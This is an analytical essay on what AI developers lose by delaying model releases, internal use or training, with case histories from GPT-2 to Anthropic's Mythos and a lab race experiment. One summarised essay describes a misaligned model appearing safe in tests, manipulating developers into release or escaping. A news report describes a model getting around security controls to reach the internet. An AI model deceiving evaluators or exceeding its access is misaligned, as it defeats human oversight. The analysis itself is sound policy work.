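If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms, and AI mainly speeds up the search for better algorithms. For overall progress to double, that search has to go roughly two to three times as fast. It also requires computing power for experiments. If work and computing power matter equally,

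rate of discovery ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close to her figure, but she used a very simple model and they were judging themselves.

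By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links recursive self-improvement to the lab's faster launches.

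Both statements could be true, because AI might do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole process, for example if human review slows the rest or the research keeps getting harder. But a manager who relied on the October report would expect to lose little by keeping a new model from researchers, while one who relied on the interview would expect to lose more.

METR's figures compare Anthropic's recent progress with its progress before October 2025, so even they don't measure how much a leader gains from exclusive use of its *newest* model. A rival today has its own models and can buy access to the best public one. Suppose Alder's researchers work at 2.0 times the old pace with their unreleased model, and Birch's work at 1.8 times with the best model they can get. Over a four-month delay, Alder makes eight months of old-pace progress and Birch makes 7.2. At its current speed,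 Alder makes the extra 0.8 months of progress in only about 12 days. The advantage would be larger if the new model were a bigger improvement on the last.

### The argument against delaying only the release

A leader benefits from being the only one to use its best model. *Beware delaying public deployment* (June 2026) treats this exclusive use as a danger to everyone else.

The essay considers a company that uses a model in-house to build a more capable one. If the first model has goals that its developers didn't intend and does most of the research, it may pass those goals on to its successor. Testing the successor before release could then be too late. A model capable of taking over might appear safe in the tests, manipulate its developers into releasing it, or escape. Competition would also make it hard to withhold such a useful product. The essay therefore concludes that internal use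 for research is a more promising point to intervene.

A delay that applies only to release does not restrict that internal use, and it widens the gap between internal and public models. Outsiders then have less warning of what is coming, and a few people in one company have abilities that nobody else has. Faster research widens the gap further, because if the pace of progress doubles, a two-month delay leaves the public as far behind as a four-month delay did before. The essay therefore raises concerns about rules such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, which could delay release without slowing internal use.

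The most serious objection to early release is that people could use a public model to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Much of the case for early release depends on the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos being "quite low", and the essay gives little evidence for that estimate.

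According to the essay, delaying future models that do pose such a risk probably makes people safer in the short term. The effect over the next one to five years is less certain, because defenders need access too, and people adapt more easily to gradual improvements than to a sudden jump. The balance may differ by subject. Attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking, but developers can more easily make a model refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders.

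A leader could instead keep its public models well behind its internal ones indefinitely, so that trusted defenders always have a head start. According to the essay, this might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term. But it would be very expensive and take a lot of discipline, and if the public models later caught up all at once, society could be badly unprepared.

The essay suggests, as a guess, that the benefits of release also outweigh the help it gives rivals, and that developers could try to block customers from using a model for frontier AI research. If that worked, a developer could release a model and keep more of its research advantage. But it would have to distinguish such research from ordinary programming, and rivals have good reason to disguise their research.

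### What the delay costs in customers and money

The developer's older models stay on sale during a delay, so it loses only the extra income the new model would have brought in. Some of that income is postponed rather than lost, because customers who wait will pay later. The loss lasts longer when customers go to a rival.

How many customers the leader loses depends on how easily they can switch. Suppose Alder and Birch each finish a new generation every four months, with Alder two months ahead, and Birch releases its models at once. Every customer uses the better available model, and customers split evenly when the two are equal.

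| Alder's release delay (months) | Alder alone in front | The two tied | Birch alone in front | Alder's share of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 months in 4 | 2 months | never | 75% |
| 1 | 1 month in 4 | 3 months | never | 62.5% |
| 2 | never | always | never | 50% |
| 3 | never | 3 months in 4 | 1 month | 37.5% |

Alder loses 12.5 percentage points for each month of delay, or 2.5 if only a fifth of customers switch this readily and the rest stay where they are. These invented numbers illustrate how a delay affects income and technical progress differently. If Alder delays only the release, it loses customers in every generation, but its research doesn't fall further behind with each one.

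Real customers probably fall between these extremes. Switching can be technically easy, as MiniMax's rapid shift to a new Claude model suggests. But MiniMax was collecting training data, while an ordinary business might have to retest its software, repeat a security review or wait for a contract to end.

A slightly better score may not persuade people to switch models. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, preferred Fable to Kimi K3. Developers rarely publish revenue for individual models, so it is hard to tell how quickly a release brings in revenue.

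During a delay, the developer also misses the chance to learn from customers' use of the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes full public release as a valuable way to find out what a model can do, and some of what people find will concern safety. A limited release can recover some of this information and some of the income, because selected customers can pay for the model and report its faults, but they will try fewer things with it than the public would.

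Lost income could eventually slow research by leaving the developer less money for computing power. In Cotra's formula, a developer with 10 percent less computing power for experiments makes discoveries about 5 percent more slowly. It would also have less computing power for training. A delay of a few weeks probably wouldn't have this effect straight away, since a large company can borrow or raise money from investors.

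Investors may not be patient, however. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) said developers have to balance safety against pressure from investors to release the models needed to keep pace.

### Keeping a model from its own researchers

Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait has almost the opposite effects. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment, which restricts neither safety research nor sales. A wait this short need not reduce income, because it can easily fit within the weeks that a model like Mythos Preview already spends in-house.

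The company loses research time, and the losses add up from one model to the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

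Lifland's two-week figure for the full automation of AI research comes from the same group's modelling. He projected a delay of about four weeks for a later milestone, the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The longer delay fits the idea that delays accumulate, but it isn't independent support for Gould and Bostock's estimate. All these figures are based on the assumption that the developer keeps delaying releases until it reaches the milestone.

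If the leader alone waited while its closest rival kept to schedule, the leader's capability lead would shrink by the 37 days. That is more than half of the 61 days that American rivals have recently taken, on average, to match a record-setting model, although the leader would lose those days gradually over many models.

A release delay can also slow rivals, but keeping an unreleased model from the developer's own researchers cannot, because rivals have no access to it anyway. If the developer releases the model while its own researchers are still barred from using it, rivals can use it for research before they do.

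The wait may still be too short to do much for safety, and Häggström calls it inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would delay development by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

How much a leader loses also depends on what the wait covers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter wait. Before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing, staff would file a digital fingerprint of its weights with an auditor and wait a fixed number of days. Until then, they couldn't use the model even for work that helps research indirectly, such as improving the company's software. The rule would also cover snapshots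 taken before training ends, which Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention.

annawang would let training continue during the wait, and staff could use an early snapshot as soon as its own wait was over. A ban on further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer snapshots for testing. It would also let new research ideas pile up, so that progress might jump when training resumed.

### The three kinds of delay compared

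The table shows the effects on a leader that delays while its rivals don't.

| What the leader delays | Capability lead | Release lead | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | stays the same, or grows if rivals would have copied the model; may shrink later if lost income slows research | shrinks by up to the full delay | falls until release, and customers may leave |
| Use of the model in research | shrinks a little with each generation | stays the same for this model; shrinks for later ones | little effect at first |
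| Training of the next model | shrinks by up to the full delay, less if other research continues | shrinks when the next model comes out | current models keep earning; the next one starts earning later |

Anthropic is now doing all three, so it risks losing income and both leads, though its rivals can't learn from the models it holds back.

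## What happened when AI developers held models back?

AI developers have held back finished models since at least 2019, and in most of the well-known cases a rival released something comparable first. The delay may have let the rival catch up, or the rival may have been about to catch up anyway. Telling which requires looking at what the rival was doing during the delay and what it could have learned from an earlier release.

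| Model held back | Finished | Released | Wait | Comparable release by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (OpenAI) | by February 2019 | November 2019 | about 9 months | August 2019 |
| LaMDA (Google) | by May 2021 | March 2023, through Bard | about 22 months | November 2022 (ChatGPT) |
| Claude, first version (Anthropic) | spring 2022 | March 2023 | about 11 months | November 2022 (ChatGPT) |
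| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months | February 2024 (Gemini Ultra) |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 2026 | June 2026, through Fable 5 | about 3½ months | April 2026 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | by September 2026 | not released; GPT-6.2 followed in November | – | unclear |

(People had to apply or join a waiting list for Claude and Bard at first, so general release came a little later.)

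### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue any text a user gave it, and it wrote well enough that OpenAI worried about fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI published the weights of a version less than a tenth of the full size, along with a paper on the method. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. At that point OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

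In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released a full-size copy, 75 days before OpenAI released its own full-size model. They said the copy took about $50,000 of computing time. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a copy in June but decided against releasing it after talking to OpenAI.

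Holding back the full GPT-2 model did little to slow the people copying it, because they worked from the paper. Still, the delay didn't shorten OpenAI's lead, and it gave OpenAI a few more months with the full model to itself. GPT-2 was an open-weight model, so a February release would have let anyone download it that day and ended the lead at once.

Larger companies soon trained bigger models than GPT-2. Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Google released one with 11 billion in October. Both companies had plenty of computing power and already knew the basic design, so they would almost certainly have trained these models no matter when OpenAI released GPT-2. OpenAI moved ahead again in 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This time it sold access to the model and didn't release the weights.

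### Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, which could hold an open-ended conversation, and said they weren't offering a public demonstration because making it safe and unbiased was difficult. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. From August 2022, it let small groups of people try LaMDA on a few narrow tasks.

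Safety wasn't the only reason Google took 22 months to release Bard after announcing LaMDA, so the whole period can't count as a safety delay. In December 2022 Google's executives told staff that a chatbot's wrong answers would hurt a large company's reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have reduced clicks on Google's search advertisements.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened Bard 16 weeks later. OpenAI didn't need to see LaMDA, because it built ChatGPT on its own GPT-3.5 models, using a general design that Google's researchers had published in 2017. ChatGPT would have arrived whether or not Google released LaMDA, but by waiting, Google lost the chance to be first.

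Google also lost researchers because of the wait. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on both chatbots and wanted Google to release one, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Their company opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022, six months before Bard. Google recovered slowly, and its Gemini 3 Pro set a record on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release.

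Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, according to *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay it published the following March. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up AI progress by demonstrating what such a model could do. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT and on the same day as GPT-4.

OpenAI has said that the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022. So OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly similar models at about the same time, and neither could have copied the other's. If Anthropic was ahead at all, it was probably in turning such a model into a good assistant. By delaying, it very likely gave up the chance to be the first company with a popular chatbot. That was a large loss, since ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release.

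But if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, OpenAI could have responded by releasing its own chatbot sooner, so Anthropic might not have been alone in the market for long. Anthropic also caught up later and was setting records by 2026, so the lost head start wasn't decisive.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's seven-month delay with GPT-4 is the clearest case of a developer holding a model back and keeping its lead. The model finished training in August 2022 and was released on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. Some people used GPT-4 before its release without knowing it, because Microsoft had built it into its Bing chatbot in February 2023.

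While OpenAI was still testing its best model, it released ChatGPT with an older, weaker one, and ChatGPT became the most popular AI product in the world. A company can thus take the commercial lead before it releases its best model.

Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4. Google made Gemini Ultra available in February 2024, about 11 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and about 18 months after OpenAI finished it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

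Holding GPT-4 back for seven months shortened OpenAI's lead by the full seven months if Google was keeping to its own schedule, but Google seems to have been reacting to OpenAI. It treated ChatGPT as an emergency, merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, and was still training Gemini in May. Gemini Ultra came out 14 months after ChatGPT. If a release of GPT-4 in August 2022 had set off the same 14-month effort, Google would have caught up in October 2023. OpenAI would have led for 14 months instead of 11, so the delay would have shortened its lead by only three months.

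This rough calculation assumes that Google would have reacted as strongly to GPT-4 as it did to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI could have sold GPT-4 on the day training ended.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented delay of 2026 involves several models with similar names. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally. Two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, share the same weights. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards, some of which are lifted in Mythos 5 for selected partners.

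| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin to use an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos Preview | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both after a government order | 108 |
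| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | 127 |

In testing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, without human help. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives this as the main reason for holding it back. Only organisations that maintain important software could use it, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the restriction, so the delay was voluntary. Anthropic also delayed internal deployment for a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems.

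The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills. One test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defences, which AISI expects would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. By 30 April, AISI had also published results for GPT-5.5. That day, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and, unlike Mythos, already available to everyone.

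| AISI test | Mythos Preview, April version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | – |
| Attack on a company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Attack on an industrial control system | not completed | not completed | 3 of 10 |

The scores for expert-level tasks come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and those for the newer version come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good at attacking the company network, Mythos would still do at least this much better by chance about one time in five. Its success in attacking the industrial system, which no model had managed before, is a better reason to think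 it had moved ahead.

OpenAI can't have caught up by copying Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic gave its partners access, far too little time to build a frontier model. The Decoder reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. On that view, OpenAI would have reached the same level even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

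The delay therefore probably reversed the order of release. If Anthropic had made Mythos Preview generally available on 7 April, it would have been first by 16 days.

Anthropic's capability lead is harder to work out. OpenAI's staff were probably using GPT-5.5 before its release, in which case the lead was less than 58 days. It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever lost that lead. The newer Mythos was another snapshot of the same model, so Anthropic may already have had a better version in-house when the two companies looked level in AISI's comparison.

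Customers gained most of the new model's non-hacking abilities in June, after 105 days, but its full hacking ability remained limited to selected partners. When Fable 5's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts Fable's hacking performance at about the level of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic used part of the wait to build those safeguards, and some of them also protect its lead. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect distillation and others that detect requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the software for large training runs. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up developers whose models may pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. If the classifiers work, rivals gain less from the release than they would have from one in February.

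In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, less than six months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. Restricting Mythos may have slowed Zhipu a little, but Zhipu could still learn from other American models, as it did when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

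### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic also shut the models down for Americans to be sure of complying, though the order didn't require this.

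The government lifted the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that Fable 5 would now send some routine tasks, including some coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Returning customers therefore got a slightly more restricted product than before.

This wasn't a release delay in the usual sense, because the government caused it and the model was already out. Unlike a usual delay, it could have held up research as well as sales, because the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

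During those 19 days, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. The new version scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent (Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*). That is a small lead on one benchmark, and OpenAI would very likely have reached that score anyway, since it had probably been working on the update before the order. But customers who wanted such a model that month had a reason to try OpenAI's.

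### How much did Anthropic give up?

Dario Amodei wrote in October that by delaying Mythos, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The delay was one of nine decisions he listed as having helped safety at a commercial cost, in defending Anthropic against criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He linked to this list in November when he made his broader claim about giving up chunks of Anthropic's commercial lead.

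Amodei was defending his company and gave no figures for the lead. The dates support part of what he said, since OpenAI released a comparable model during the delay. But if GPT-5.5 is the right comparison, the lead was under two months, not several. He may have been thinking of abilities other than hacking, in which Anthropic could have been further ahead.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions had substantial downsides. He also thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If that applies to Mythos, some of the lost lead wasn't due to safety concerns.

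### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September it decided to hold the model back (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). Reuters reported that month that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

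OpenAI hasn't given a finishing date for GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2 is at least as capable, customers got GPT-6.1's capabilities a month or two later than planned. GPT-6.2 entered the Artificial Analysis index in second place, so OpenAI didn't lead on that measure after the delay.

It's unclear whether GPT-6.1 would have led in October, because outsiders never got to test it against the models then on sale. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. If OpenAI lost ground that autumn, the training delay may have contributed as much as not releasing GPT-6.1.

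The shelved model also shows why a planned release date is a poor starting point for measuring a delay. A developer that finds a serious fault during testing doesn't yet have the product it meant to sell. Intel was in the same position with the faulty Pentium III, although it sold the chip before the fault was found.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model by at least six weeks. The company postponed pretraining, as *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported, so there is no finished model to hold back. Other news reports differed on what was delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described both a paused release and postponed training, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson,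 2026) described a delay to the release and to employees' use.

The confusion is understandable, because Amodei described other delays in the same essay. One was the recent pause in general releases. Johnson quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic's systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Amodei didn't say in that passage how long either restriction lasted.

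Reassigning staff may set Anthropic back more than the calendar delay does. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Nolan reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves could slow the next model well after pretraining starts in January, although better security would also make it harder for rivals to steal Anthropic's work.

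It is too early to know whether any rival will gain from this. Once pretraining begins, Anthropic still has to finish it, complete the later training steps and test the model.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can directly measure how much of its lead a company lost by delaying a release, because that would require seeing the same company release the same model immediately against the same rivals. The best substitute is to check whether a rival had access to the held-back model and time to use what it learned. By that test, ChatGPT and GPT-5.5 were developed independently of the held-back models. Google was at least partly reacting to OpenAI when it pursued GPT-4, and the people who copied GPT-2 were reacting to a paper.

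GPT-5.5 came out 58 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally. American rivals have taken an average of 61 days to match a released model, so OpenAI took about as long as it might have if Anthropic had released Mythos immediately. This suggests that the delay neither helped nor slowed OpenAI much, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single case and matching times vary a lot between models.

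A developer's reasons for ending a delay can also make waiting look worse than it was. Google hurried to release Bard because ChatGPT had appeared, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between it and the best public models was smaller. In both cases a rival's progress helped to end the delay, so the rival was bound to come first. Waiting can look better than it was when a company is so far ahead that it can delay with little risk of being overtaken. OpenAI may have been in that position with GPT-4, and its long lead afterwards may have had nothing to do with the delay.

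The list of cases isn't representative either. Companies announce a delay when a model is unusually powerful or when they want credit for caution. If a model spends an extra three weeks in testing and no rival appears in that time, the delay rarely makes the news.

Revenue figures can't show whether the Mythos delay and the government's order hurt Anthropic. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the company added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes both events. But they attribute much of the growth to Claude Code, a product that works with several models. Anthropic's older models also stayed on sale, and businesses were buying many more coding tools.

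Suppose Alder's revenue doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion while it holds back a model. If it had released the model immediately, revenue might have reached $25 billion, or it might still have been $20 billion because Alder was already selling all the computing power it had. The accounts would look the same either way. Falling revenue would be just as hard to interpret, since a price cut or a rival's better product could cause it.

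Share prices are also ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei announced the six-week delay. Investors may have liked the caution or thought the delay too short to matter. But rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have moved the price.

The dates when companies first had their models in-house would be more useful than any of these figures. Anthropic has published that date for Mythos Preview. If OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.5, anyone could calculate how far ahead Anthropic was when it decided to wait.

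## Does fear of losing the lead make developers cut testing?

A developer has to decide how long to test a model without knowing when its rivals will release theirs. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it couldn't know that OpenAI would release a comparable model 16 days later. A developer that overestimates the danger of being overtaken may cut its tests to protect a lead it would have kept despite the delay.

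### Reports of shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4's testers had six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. The sources said OpenAI shortened testing because it wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

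Short tests can miss dangers. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangers only two months into testing.

The six months may exaggerate the contrast, because OpenAI spent that time making GPT-4 safer as well as testing it. The documented testing periods also don't show a steady decline, since METR had longer with o3 (the subject of The Decoder's article) than with o1-preview the year before. METR had six days with o1-preview, which fits poorly with the idea that close rivals cause short tests, because no rival matched that model for about four months. But METR is only one tester, and others may have had less time with o3.

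Similar complaints came from across the industry in July 2026. Some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios didn't name the companies.

### Other reasons for shorter tests

OpenAI responded to the 2025 report by saying that automated tools let it test faster. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations". If the results are unclear, OpenAI's safety advisers can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve human experts or laboratory work. Automation could reasonably shorten the testing of a clearly harmless model, but it does less for a borderline model that needs a deep dive. Automation also doesn't explain why the Financial Times' sources thought testing had become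 less thorough.

Developers also release models more often, and many releases are small updates. Under OpenAI's framework, a model distilled or fine-tuned from one that stayed below the "High" risk threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. Frequent testing can also make tests less thorough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, records that the company once required a full assessment every three months and found that this self-imposed deadline pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Still, companies probably release so often partly because their rivals do, so this explanation for weaker testing overlaps with fear of losing the lead.

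Outside testers have practical problems too. They often share one connection to the model, with a cap on requests, and large tests use a lot of expensive computing power. One evaluation company told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished security flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. These problems reduce how much testing can be done in a given number of days. Testers also have little power to ask for more, because companies give them access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher.

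Finally, some testing may have moved to an earlier stage, as Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, recommends. A developer that took this advice might test more in total and still give outsiders only a few days at the end. For these reasons, a short final test is weak evidence that a developer fears losing its lead. The sources' statements about OpenAI's motive are more direct evidence, but the sources were anonymous and their statements concern only one company.

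### What developers' policies say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competitors into their safety policies. OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on three conditions:

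- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's shorter statement that "we may adjust our requirements", but the full clause has conditions that make it narrower. The argument for the clause also differs from fear of losing the lead, because withholding a dangerous model prevents less harm when another is already available, whoever is ahead. But OpenAI would be assessing a competitor while losing customers to it, so commercial pressure could easily influence the result. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, and the clause may change.

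Anthropic's policy explicitly refers to a lead. Until February 2026, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the current version, from July 2026, the company's promises depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

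| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
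| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row isn't in the policy. It covers the case that the other three leave out, in which a developer would most fear losing its lead. The first row may rarely apply, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and American rivals have recently taken about two months to match one another. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it remains free to do so.

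Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet the policy states that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic weakened a promise because it expected that to happen, which is the clearest documented example of fear changing a developer's rules.

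Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy weakened the company's promise to delay, but this changed less than it might seem. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who pushed for the revision, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A weaker promise to delay also doesn't by itself mean less testing. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview after the change, although its policy didn't require this.

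### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tried to observe the effect of competition directly. They recruited people online to play companies in a technology race and analysed the choices of 338 of them, nearly all in complete pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Players could see each other's previous choices and positions.

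The players also earned points in every round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

The danger was that a winner could suffer a "setback" and lose everything:

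chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe

Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The next table shows what players could expect from a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

| Choices over nine rounds | First player's expected points | Second player's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 |
| First player Unsafe once, all other choices Safe | 103 | 9 |
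| Both always Unsafe | 27 | 27 |

One Unsafe choice is enough to beat a careful rival, with only about a 7 percent chance of a setback. But if both players try to stay ahead this way for the whole race, each gets less than half of what they would have had by staying safe.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Players behaved almost identically at the two higher risks, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference. Players' general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

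The opponent's last move mattered most. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report a regression coefficient for the effect of position, not separate percentages for players who were behind and ahead. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. If a player who was level had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, a player one step ahead would choose it about 43 percent of the time, and a player one step behind about 57 percent.

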